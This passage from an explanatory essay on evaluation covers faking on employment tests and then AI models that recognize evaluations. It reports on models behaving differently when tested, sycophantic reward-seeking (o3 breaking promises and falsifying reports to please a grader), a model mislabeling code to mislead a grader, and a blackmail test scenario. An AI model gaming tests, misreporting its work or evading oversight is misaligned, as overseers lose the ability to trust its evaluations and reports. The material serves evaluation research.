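The case for limiting authority also seems to apply to AI, though this is an inference from research on people. A developer that requires human approval before a model deletes data or sends money doesn't need to predict which session will go wrong. The Army's results suggest that imperfect predictions could also help a monitor choose which conversations people read, since an unnecessary reading does little harm compared with an unnecessary discharge, at least if users' privacy is protected. But the monitor would have to concentrate the risk in a far smaller share of cases than the Army's model did, because five percent of a billion daily conversations is 50 million, too many for people to read.

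## What faking does to employment tests

Anyone who wants a job has some reason to shade their answers on an employment test, and personality questionnaires make this easy. An applicant asked whether they agree with "I am a productive person" can see which answer the employer wants, and the employer usually can't check whether that answer is true. *The Organization Man*, a well-known 1956 book about corporate life, included an appendix on how to cheat on personality tests.

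Psychologists agree that people can deliberately raise their scores on employment tests. They have argued for decades about how many applicants do so and whether it makes the tests worse at predicting behavior.

### How much applicants fake

Researchers test whether people can fake by asking volunteers to answer a questionnaire twice, first honestly and then to make the best possible impression, or by giving the two instructions to separate groups. In *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts*, Morgeson, Campion and colleagues (2007) counted 39 studies of whether people can distort their answers, and virtually all found that they can. A 1995 meta-analysis by Ones, Viswesvaran and Korbin found that faking raised scores by nearly half a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the ranking to about the 68th percentile. In 1999 Viswesvaran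 and Ones reported gains of about half to nearly one standard deviation, depending on the trait and the design of the experiment.

Real applicants seem to fake less than they could. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (Birkeland, Manson and colleagues, 2006) compared job applicants with non-applicants. Applicants scored higher, especially on traits that mattered for the job, but the differences were smaller than in the experiments where researchers told people to fake.

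*The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions* (Rosse, Stecher and colleagues, 1998) compared job applicants with employees at a property management firm in a Colorado ski resort. The researchers gave a personality questionnaire to 197 applicants for jobs such as housekeeper and desk clerk, and to 73 employees in the same jobs who knew that managers wouldn't see their answers. The questionnaire included a faking scale, a set of questions meant to catch people who describe themselves as implausibly virtuous. Applicants scored 1.09 standard deviations higher on this scale than employees, and 13 percent of applicants scored more than three standard deviations above the employees' average. Applicants also gave more favorable answers about almost every trait, by 0.65 standard deviations on average.

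Applicants might differ from employees, although Rosse and colleagues thought this unlikely because the firm had recruited both from the same labor market. Griffith, Chmielowski and Yoshita (2007), in *Do applicants fake?*, avoided the problem by contacting people who had applied for a job and asking them to take the same test again honestly. Between 30 and 50 percent had raised their scores when applying, depending on how large a change the researchers required before ruling out chance. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests*, a meta-analysis of 20 studies with this design, confirmed that people exaggerate when a job is at stake and found that the size of the effect depends on whether they first take the test as applicants or honestly.

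### The dispute over prediction

If faking raised every applicant's score by the same amount, the employer would only have to raise the pass mark. The ranking of applicants and the validity coefficient would stay the same. Faking does damage when some people fake more than others. Morgeson and colleagues found three studies of whether people differ in how much they fake, and all three reported that they do.

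Researchers have still had trouble showing that faking makes the tests less valid. Morgeson and colleagues counted eight studies that found faking affected validity and ten that found it didn't. One of the largest, by Hough and colleagues in 1990, compared people who seemed to answer accurately with people whose answers were suspiciously favorable. The test's validity differed significantly between the two groups in fewer than a third of the comparisons. But Rosse and colleagues point out that the participants were military personnel who took the test after they had been sworn in, when they had much less to gain from faking.

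A 1996 meta-analysis by Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss found that statistically removing the effect of faking from test scores did not raise their correlation with job performance, which it should have done if faking just added noise. Scores on *social desirability scales*, which measure how favorably people present themselves, also had almost no correlation with job performance (.01) or counterproductive work behavior (−.03). In *The Effects of Social Desirability and Faking on Personality and Integrity Assessment*, Ones and Viswesvaran (1998) concluded that faking was not much of a concern for personality or honesty tests.

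Ones and colleagues reported validities for honesty tests taken by job applicants, who had a reason to fake, so those figures already reflect any loss of validity from ordinary faking.

Some psychologists go further and treat faking as a useful sign, since an applicant who knows which answers sound good presumably understands what an employer expects. Rosse and colleagues accept that this could help in jobs with brief, superficial customer contact, but they consider it a bad quality in an auditor, who is supposed to give the correct answer even when nobody wants to hear it.

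Their main objection is that a correlation summarizes the whole range of scores, so it can stay almost the same while the order of the top few applicants changes completely.

### How fakers reach the top of the list

Suppose 1,000 applicants take a test that would correlate .30 with later performance if everyone answered honestly. Fifty of them fake, which raises their scores by two standard deviations. They are otherwise similar to the others.

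The faking increases the variance of the scores from 1 to 1 + (2² × .05 × .95), or 1.19. The added variance is unrelated to performance, so the correlation falls to .30 ÷ √1.19, or about .28. A validation study of a few hundred people couldn't detect such a small drop.

If the employer hires the 50 top scorers, though, about 26 of them (52 percent) will be fakers, although fakers were only 5 percent of the applicants. The new employees will still perform .46 standard deviations better than the average applicant, but the advantage would have been .62 if everyone had been honest. The employer loses about a quarter of the benefit of testing and could not easily tell this from the validity coefficient.

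Rosse and colleagues found a more extreme version of this at the ski resort. They ranked the 162 applicants who had complete data by conscientiousness, a trait that employers often test for, and counted the applicants whose faking scores were more than three standard deviations above the employees' average:

| Share of applicants hired | Number hired | Extreme fakers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 7 (88%) |
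| 10% | 16 | 9 (56%) |
| 20% | 32 | 14 (44%) |
| 50% | 81 | 19 (23%) |
| 70% | 113 | 21 (19%) |
| 100% | 162 | 21 (13%) |

The firm also used an ability test and an interview to hire people, so these calculations show only what would have happened if it had used this one test. The study did not measure how well anyone later performed. A high score on the faking scale also doesn't prove that someone faked. Even among employees, who had little reason to fake, scores on the scale correlated about .4 with two of the six parts of the conscientiousness measure, so some of the people flagged may have been unusually careful and orderly. Still, if even half of the seven suspected fakers in the top eight were faking, the firm would have been wrong to think it was choosing the most conscientious people.

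### Selecting the best or screening out the worst

Faking does much less damage when an employer uses a test only to reject the worst applicants. In the example with 1,000 people, suppose the employer rejects the 100 lowest scorers and hires everyone else. All 50 fakers pass, but about 45 of them would have passed anyway. The average performance of the people hired is practically the same as without faking (.058 standard deviations above the average applicant, compared with .059).

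In *Faking and Selection*, Mueller-Hanson and colleagues (2003) tested this contrast by giving only some participants an incentive to score well on a personality measure. Scores predicted later performance less well in the incentive group, particularly among the high scorers. When the researchers pooled the two groups as applicants and selected only a few, a disproportionate share of those selected came from the incentive group.

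This suggests that employers should use fakable tests to screen people out. That seems right for ordinary performance but is much less reassuring for rare, serious misconduct, because the average no longer matters and the few fakers who should have failed may matter a great deal. At the ski resort, rejecting the lowest-scoring 30 percent of applicants would have removed none of the 21 extreme fakers.

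The hiring test described earlier removed 31 percent of future serious offenders by rejecting the worst-scoring tenth of applicants. If half of those offenders faked well enough to pass, the test would remove only about 15 percent. These fakers would be five in every 1,000 applicants, too few to visibly change the applicants' average score. Few validation studies would be large enough to show the drop in the share removed.

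It is unclear whether offenders fake more than other people. Rosse and colleagues suspected that many extreme fakers would be dishonest in other ways too, but said they had no data on this. The correlation of −.03 between social desirability and counterproductive behavior suggests no general connection. But that figure covers all kinds of misconduct, most of it minor, and the scales it relies on measure deliberate faking poorly.

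Deciding whether to release an AI model also screens out bad candidates, so the same asymmetry should apply, though this is an inference from hiring. A failed safety evaluation remains informative even if some models can fake, because a model would rarely have a reason to fake misbehavior. Faking makes a pass weaker evidence of safety, and how much weaker depends on whether the dangerous models are the ones that fake.

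### Lie scales, corrections and warnings

Employers have tried to catch fakers with social desirability scales, often called lie scales, for as long as they have used personality tests. A typical scale asks about small failings that nearly everyone has. Someone who denies all of them is probably faking, overrating themselves, or unusually well behaved.

Psychologists distinguish two reasons for a high score. People may sincerely believe their flattering answers (*self-deception*), or they may choose those answers to get something, such as a job (*impression management*). Only impression management is faking in the usual sense, and it depends much more on circumstances. But many older scales mix the two. Since self-deception goes along with high self-esteem and low levels of depression, an employer who penalizes high scores on such a scale is partly penalizing people for being well adjusted.

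The obvious remedy is to lower the test scores of people who score high on the lie scale. When Rosse and colleagues tried this with their applicants, the number of extreme fakers fell from seven to four among the top eight and from 14 to eight among the top 32, but only from nine to eight among the top 16. The person who ranked first after the correction had ranked 14th before it, and would have been rejected if the firm had hired only eight people using the uncorrected scores.

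Correcting scores for faking changes who gets hired, but it doesn't necessarily improve the selection. *Social Desirability Corrections in Personality Measurement* (Ellingson, Sackett and Hough, 1999) used data from people who had taken the same test both honestly and while faking, and found that correcting the faked scores didn't recover the honest ones. A single score on a lie scale can't show how much a person exaggerated on each trait.

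An employer could instead refuse to hire anyone with a suspicious score. In *The Impact of Corrections for Faking on the Validity of Noncognitive Measures*, Schmitt and Oswald (2006) simulated this and found that replacing suspected fakers with the next-best applicants changed the average performance of those hired by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. Correcting the suspected fakers' scores had an even smaller effect. The gain is limited because the test is a weak predictor of performance even without faking. In the example with 1,000 applicants, a perfect lie detector that removed all 50 fakers and nobody else would raise the average performance of the 50 people hired from .46 to .61.

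For ordinary hiring, this is a good reason not to worry much about lie scales. It isn't enough when one bad hire could do enormous harm, because average performance could stay the same while the number of dangerous employees changed.

Employers can also try to discourage faking, such as by warning applicants that the test can detect it. Morgeson and colleagues found ten studies of ways to reduce faking. Three reported some success, two mixed results and two little success, while the other three only recommended methods. Of 33 studies on detecting faking, 12 had some success, seven failed and 14 proposed methods that might work. Morgeson and colleagues, who include five former editors of the field's two leading journals, concluded that no technique adequately solves the problem. They also doubted that faking was the main problem with personality tests, because the tests predict job performance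 poorly in any case.

Newer methods look for signs of faking in the answers themselves. *What if applicants fake their responses* (Seitz et al., 2025) used data from 3,046 real applicants to build a statistical model intended to separate a person's traits from their tendency to choose desirable answers. Such a model can use far more information than a single lie scale. Researchers still have to show that its adjusted scores predict conduct better, and earlier corrections were disappointing in this respect.

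### What people do when they are watched

People can also behave differently during a test without lying. The US Army's soldiers, who did set tasks while an observer watched, were showing their maximum performance rather than their typical performance. Lee Cronbach had already drawn this distinction in the 1960 edition of his textbook on psychological testing, where he said ability tests measure maximum performance and personality questionnaires measure typical performance. Faking blurs the distinction, because an applicant who works out the right answers to questions about their habits is treating the questionnaire as an ability test.

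Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied Cronbach's distinction to job performance in a 1988 study of supermarket cashiers. They measured typical performance by the average number of items each cashier scanned during ordinary shifts, along with the number of mistakes. They measured maximum performance by timing the cashiers on set occasions when the cashiers knew they were being tested. The two measures were only weakly related, so the fastest cashiers during the tests were often not the fastest on an ordinary day.

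Supervisors' ratings of the cashiers agreed more closely with maximum than with typical performance, probably because people work harder when the boss is nearby, so the boss mostly sees them at their best. Many validation studies judge a test by how well it predicts such ratings. A test could therefore appear to predict everyday work when it actually predicts how people work in front of a supervisor.

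Sackett and colleagues attribute the gap to effort. Almost everyone tries hard during a short, watched test, so differences in performance mostly reflect ability. In ordinary work, they also reflect differences in effort.

Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, tested this explanation with 138 students who spent an hour and a half looking up prices on two retailers' websites. The task was dull enough that eight other students walked out. The students found .87 correct prices a minute while the experimenter was present and evaluating them, compared with .65 before and .70 afterwards.

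The students' knowledge of the task correlated .50 with their output while they were being evaluated, and .33 and .25 in the other two periods. Their effort, measured by how many relevant clicks they made, correlated .21 with output under evaluation, and .41 and .44 in the other periods. Being evaluated therefore made their output a better measure of what they could do and a worse measure of how hard they chose to work.

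*Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) found much the same outside the laboratory. Business students rated their classmates' teamwork both over a term and during five days when everyone was under more pressure to do well. Ability and motivation both predicted teamwork over the term, but only ability predicted it during the five days.

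*The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance* (Beus and Whitman, 2012) combined the results of earlier studies and found a correlation of .42 between how well people perform from day to day and how well they perform when evaluated. If both follow a bell curve, only about 28 percent of the people in the worst tenth from day to day would also be in the worst tenth when evaluated. The rest would rank higher in the evaluation, and some would look good.

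The true correlation between typical and maximum performance could be stronger. Sackett warned in 2007 that few studies had measured both in the same way, at the same time and equally reliably, and differences in measurement tend to lower a correlation. Short laboratory experiments also can't show what happens over months of work. Still, Cascio and Aguinis (2001) point out in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* that applicants take tests under conditions that bring out their best, while employers usually judge them on typical performance once hired. They think this mismatch may partly explain why hiring procedures seldom reach a validity above about .50.

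All of this research concerns job performance, not theft or violence. It seems reasonable to expect a larger gap for misconduct, since a thief has more reason than a slow cashier to behave differently in front of a supervisor. A short, watched trial would then mainly show that a person knows the rules and can follow them. The same would apply to an AI model only if it could tell a test from real use, which researchers have to establish separately.

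## Whether AI models behave differently when tested

Unlike a job applicant, an AI model has to infer from the text it receives whether it is being tested. If it can, its results may show its best behavior rather than its usual behavior, as with the supermarket cashiers. Training can also raise a model's test scores without improving its behavior outside the tests.

### Recognizing a test

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked nine leading models to tell them apart. The best scores were .83 overall and .95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). Guessing scores .50 on this scale, which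 is the one used earlier for the polygraph.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and newer tests. Scores ranged from .76 to .89, and the newest model from each of the three big American developers scored higher than that company's older ones. They also found a flaw in the usual method, because about 11 percent of the variation in how test-like a real conversation seemed was due to which model had written the replies. Every judge rated the same Claude model's replies as the most natural, so a careless mix of transcripts can change which model looks best at spotting tests.

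Some of models' apparent ability to tell tests from real use is just sensitivity to format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 openly available models. Of these, 24 beat chance, and the best scored .71. They then used prompts in which some real requests looked like exam questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best score fell to .62, and several models that had done well fell to about chance. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports a similar problem with attempts to detect this awareness from a model's internal activity.

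If tests have a recognizable format that real use lacks, a model can behave differently in tests by responding to the format alone. Whether it also understands that it is being tested therefore matters less to a developer than it might seem. This suggests that better-disguised tests would help.

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could recognize a set of tests like OpenAI's own as tests. They gave a separate copy of the model each full transcript and asked whether it came from a test. A monitor also checked the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote before answering for explicit statements that it was in an *alignment test*, a test of whether it would misbehave. Another monitor looked for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will check or score the work.

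| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Alignment test mentioned in reasoning | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The copy that labeled the transcripts relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mislabeled came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

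Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 continue real past conversations, a method called deployment simulation. All three rates were then within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. At most about 14 percent of the simulated conversations therefore looked like tests to the model, compared with nearly all of the traditional ones.

### Recognition that a model doesn't mention

GPT-5.2 could identify almost every test when asked, but it mentioned being tested far less often without being asked. It may not have considered whether it was being tested until asked, or it may have recognized the test and not said so. A developer who relies on models' written reasoning can't tell which happened.

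For a while, models mentioned being tested more and more often. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of doing so rose from 20 to 80 percent over its training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

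A model can recognize more tests than its predecessor while remarking on them less often. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models after a session whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 12.5 percent of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, recognized 45.5 percent. The rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 percent for Opus 4.6. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) use these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* to argue that the rate of unprompted remarks is a lower bound on the rate of recognition.

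Researchers have therefore tried to detect whether a model recognizes a test from its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. Heidari and colleagues used activations to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open models they studied, with scores above .70. But how closely a prompt's activations resembled those of test prompts was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test in its answer. The correlation never exceeded .19, and for most of the models it was no higher than with a random direction in the activations.

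*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic method for turning a model's activations into sentences. One copy of the model writes a description of the activations, another tries to rebuild them from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilding accurate. Applied to Opus 4.6, the method found signs of test recognition in more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model had never mentioned a test. The method also found signs in two of 50 real coding sessions, both conversations about designing evaluations.

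One of these tests gives the model a chance to blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined, and its written reasoning never suggested that the scenario was a test, but descriptions of its activations referred to a constructed scenario meant to manipulate it. Such descriptions are useful leads but not proof, because they often contain false details. Across this evaluation, they also showed less awareness of being tested than the model expressed in writing.

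Checking any such method is hard because nobody knows for certain when a model has recognized a test. Donnelly and colleagues avoided this problem by training a model to print a particular symbol in its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried three families of tools for reading activations, without adapting the tools to the symbol, and none reliably predicted when it would appear. They didn't include Anthropic's method, so it may do better. Developers have good evidence that models can recognize tests without saying so, but can't yet reliably tell which answers this affected.

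How often the same model recognized a test depended heavily on the kind of test. When its instructions identified it as one of the models trained to use the symbol, it marked 99.7 percent of the questions in a general knowledge benchmark, but only 5 percent of a standard set of harmful requests. It marked about 15 percent of real conversations.

### Whether recognition changes behavior

A model could recognize a test without behaving differently. Determining whether recognition changes behavior requires experiments that alter the model's instructions, written reasoning or activations to change whether it identifies its situation as a test.

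In 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues edited the reasoning of models in scenarios where they could misbehave secretly. According to Donnelly and colleagues, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often the models took covert actions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic altered the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of tests, the model became more likely to misbehave in some of the scenarios designed to tempt it. These results worry developers most because they suggest that a good score depends partly on the model recognizing the test.

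Other experiments found smaller or less consistent effects. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem raised and lowered test awareness in several open models, and the effects on safety varied in size and direction. Knecht and colleagues (2026) added and removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open models, and the models' answers changed little or not at all. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a *compliance gap* of more than 1 percent. The compliance gap is the difference between how readily a model complies with requests when it thinks it is being observed and when it thinks it is not.

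Changing the instructions also has mixed effects. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0 percent of the plain requests, 13.2 percent when told that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2 percent when told that the situation was real. Telling models the situation was real lowered compliance at least as much as mentioning a grader did. If models simply behaved better in tests, we would expect it to raise compliance.

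Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, by up to 30 percentage points. So models may respond to how much seems to be at stake, and an obviously artificial test could make a model look worse than it is. However, only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and introduction showed a statistically significant effect.

A model's recognition that it is being tested can also affect its actions without appearing in its reasoning. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied models trained to use a harmless coding habit more often in tests than in real use. After the researchers resampled the reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained, the models still used the habit more often in tests, by 7.0 percentage points in one model and 65.3 in another. Because the models were deliberately trained to behave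 this way, the experiment shows that such an effect is possible but doesn't establish how common it is.

Evidence from ordinary transcripts is weaker. Williams and colleagues had monitors rate how much thoughts about testing or scoring influenced GPT-5.2's decisions, and the ratings were higher in alignment tests than in simulated deployments. Anthropic reported a link between awareness of being tested and concrete choices in Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts. In both cases someone judged the influence from a transcript, and nobody reran the session without the awareness to see whether the choice would change.

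These studies show that some models behave much better in some situations when they recognize a test, but they don't support the claim that models generally do. A small average effect across 25 models gives a developer little reassurance about releasing a different one, especially if the concern is a rare act that those studies didn't measure.

We can work out how much recognition could matter for rare failures by assuming the worst: a model that never misbehaves once it has recognized a test. Only the tests it doesn't recognize then count toward n in the 3/n rule. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 tests and sees no failures:

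| Share of tests recognized | Tests that count | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 45.5% | 54,500 | 5.5 in 100,000 |
| 98.9% | 1,100 | 270 in 100,000 |
| 100% | 0 | None |

If the model recognizes about half of the tests, as Opus 4.6 did when asked, this weakens the evidence surprisingly little. The evidence becomes nearly useless only when the model recognizes almost all of them, as GPT-5.2 did when asked. No study shows that a released model behaves like the one in this calculation, and models probably recognize fewer tests unprompted than when asked. But the calculation suggests that making even a modest share of tests unrecognizable would strengthen the evidence considerably, provided those tests cover the same dangers as the rest.

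### Siding with the grader

A model can also score well because it has learned to produce what graders reward. In reinforcement learning, a training method based on trial and error, an automatic grader scores the model's outputs, and the model becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that scored well. It might learn to do what its developers intended, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

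Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that described the reverse. If a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, the two copies should behave differently.

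The researchers then gave the models a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and had to break the promise to finish the task. These are the shares of attempts, out of about 300 in each case, in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
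| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The pattern was similar in a task that tempted the models to falsify reports and in trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader over users, company leaders or European law more often than earlier versions did. When the conflict in the documents was between two of the other parties, the models' choices changed comparatively little over training.

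Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including that the later versions had learned the documents better, and found none that accounted for the results. They also tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, but for the model trained to please users, it wrongly identified the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

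Training models to cheat for reward made them shift further toward the grader's preference. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

These figures come from unreleased versions without safety training, and mostly from coding, so we can't use them to estimate how often released models side with graders. But they show why passing an honesty evaluation may be weak evidence of honesty. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader valued honesty. An evaluator who saw only that result would have had no reason to expect the 87 percent.

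Released models show milder signs of the same behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number after its instructions had hinted that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though small changes to the prompt could change this.

### Training that fits the test

Training a model on cases like those it handled badly in an evaluation may improve its score on that evaluation without improving its behavior elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas. The models scored better on that test but did no better in separate audits.

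Other kinds of training did carry over. When the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehavior on the test fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from being tempted to misbehave. Misbehavior also fell when they trained on documents about the principles Claude is supposed to follow and on stories of AI systems behaving well.

To find out whether an improvement goes beyond the test used in training, a developer needs a second test that played no part in the training. If misbehavior falls from 20 percent to 1 percent on the first test but only from 20 to 18 percent on the second, the smaller drop is the better measure of how much the model's behavior changed. But if the developer keeps adjusting the training until the model also passes the second test, that test's results will overstate the improvement too.

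A model's tendency to please graders could make this problem worse. If developers train a model against misbehavior they saw in a test, it may learn only what graders reward in that kind of situation. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from Schoen's group that training against covert misbehavior carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training.

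Models can also learn about tests from descriptions of them in training data. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) found that knowing how evaluations work may make a model score as safer, even when it never mentions a test. A well-known public test may therefore become less informative over time, even if no developer deliberately trains on it.

### What models say about themselves

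Asking a model what it will do would be an easier way to predict its behavior. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that models could describe behavior they had learned in training, such as writing insecure code. But Jung and colleagues found that the models that sounded least prejudiced in questionnaires tended to behave worst.

The promise experiment compares words and actions more directly. Even before it had read any of the invented documents, the late version of o3 broke its promise about 87 percent of the time. The task required the promise, so the model didn't volunteer it, but anyone who relied on it would still usually have been wrong.

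Models' reports of what they have already done are more reliable, though not reliable enough to replace checking. Williams and colleagues' graders found that, in real conversations, GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have completed work in about 259 of every 100,000 replies and misstated or invented tool results in about 207. These rates count all replies, including the many in which the model had no work or tool results to report, so the share of such reports that are false must be higher.

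A model can give a false report without trying to deceive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a test in which Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491, the correct answer, without mentioning that the tool disagreed. Its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and noticed the conflict only as it wrote the reply. Deception seems more likely in a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use a certain kind of shortcut in a program, but it used one anyway and labeled the program as free of them. The descriptions of its activations suggested that the label was meant to mislead a grader.

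A model that hides misbehavior could give a false account of its actions, so users and developers would do better to check records of what it did. Researchers who ask a model whether it thought it was in a test need the same caution, because it could answer that question falsely too.

### More realistic tests

If models recognize tests by their artificial features, developers can try to remove those features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like real requests, for example by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone puzzled by a lab result. Signs that a model recognized the test without saying so fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the drops were small enough to be due to chance.

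Agents are harder to test realistically because they use tools that read and change files, databases and websites. Giving an untested model access to the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools, then showed a third model a real session and a simulated one and asked it which was real. With a basic simulator, the third model chose the simulated session 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the simulator could consult resources including the original session, a copy of the code and records of past tool use.

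Adding realistic detail to a test doesn't always keep an AI model from recognizing it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that recognition depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. A scenario with a convincing company and convincing emails may still look like a test if it gives the model a task that no real company would.

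Replaying real conversations avoids many of these problems, but in the comparison with traditional tests, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. Before a release, a new model has to continue an older model's conversations. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected how test-like a conversation seemed after they replaced up to nine of its last messages. A new model might therefore detect that the earlier replies aren't its own, and nobody has shown how often that would make it suspect a test.

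Realistic replays can make forecasts of common misbehavior more trustworthy, but they help less with rare and severe acts. Ordinary conversations seldom give a model the chance to sabotage a safety system or blackmail someone, so developers still depend mostly on invented situations to test for such acts. Models are most likely to recognize these situations as tests. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how its work would be checked in 62 to 76 percent of alignment tests, compared with 0.12 percent of real conversations.

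## Forecasting the worst failures from near-failures

A developer who runs thousands of tests without a failure can still learn from how close each test came to one. The 3/n bound discards that information, because it treats a prompt the model would always refuse the same as one it would refuse 98 times in 100. Jones and colleagues instead measure how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure, then extrapolate from the worst few to a deployment much larger than the test.

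### Elicitation probability

A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on the first attempt and a harmful answer on the hundredth. The *elicitation probability* of a prompt, written p, is the probability that a single answer to it shows the behavior of concern. An ordinary test samples one answer and records a pass or a fail, so a prompt with p = 0.02 and a prompt with p = 0.000000001 will both almost always pass. But if thousands of people send similar prompts after release, only the first is a serious problem.

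If the behavior is producing one exact sentence, researchers can calculate p without waiting for a failure by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word. If a harmful answer could take many forms, they have to sample answers repeatedly and count the bad ones. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts have a small but nonzero p, including *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) that look useless because the model nearly always refuses them.

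### Extending the line

The method needs a few hundred or a few thousand test prompts from the same source as the prompts expected in deployment. Researchers convert each prompt's p into a score,

−log(−log p)

using natural logarithms, so that a higher p gives a higher score. They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity, which is how many prompts it takes, on average, to find one at least that risky. Among 1,000 test prompts, the highest score has a rarity of about 1 in 1,000, the second about 1 in 500, and so on. They then fit a straight line to the ten points and extend it to the size of the deployment.

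Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line on this plot. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws tends to follow one of three types of distribution. For the Gumbel type, each fixed increase in the score makes prompts rarer by the same factor, which produces a straight line. Jones and colleagues had no proof that elicitation probabilities belong to this type. They justified the choice by analogy with the regular way models improve with more training, and checked it with experiments.

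A line through two points shows how the extrapolation works. Suppose the 1-in-100 prompt has p = 10⁻⁶ and the 1-in-1,000 prompt has p = 10⁻⁴. Their scores are about −2.63 and −2.22, so the line rises by about 0.41 for each tenfold increase in rarity. Adding 0.41 to the score divides the exponent of p by about 1.5, so the exponent goes from −6 to −4, and then to −2.67, −1.78 and −1.19 for the 1-in-10,000, 1-in-100,000 and 1-in-1,000,000 prompts.

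| Rarity of the prompt | Elicitation probability | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 0.065 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues use such a line to make three forecasts, including *worst-query risk* and *behavior frequency*. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the prompts in a deployment. In this example, it would be about 6.5 percent for a million prompts. Behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. For a threshold of 10 percent, the forecast is about one prompt in 2.6 million.

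*Aggregate risk* is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers every prompt once. If the line in the example holds throughout, a million prompts would produce about 1.3 failures on average, with about a 74 percent chance of at least one. The worst single prompt has only a 6.5 percent chance of failure, but many less risky prompts each add a little to the total. A developer could therefore expect a failure even after finding no prompt that reliably breaks the model.

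By comparison, the 3/n bound from 1,000 tests with no failures would allow up to 3,000 failures in a million uses. The extrapolation gives a much more precise answer from the same number of prompts, but only by assuming that the line continues.

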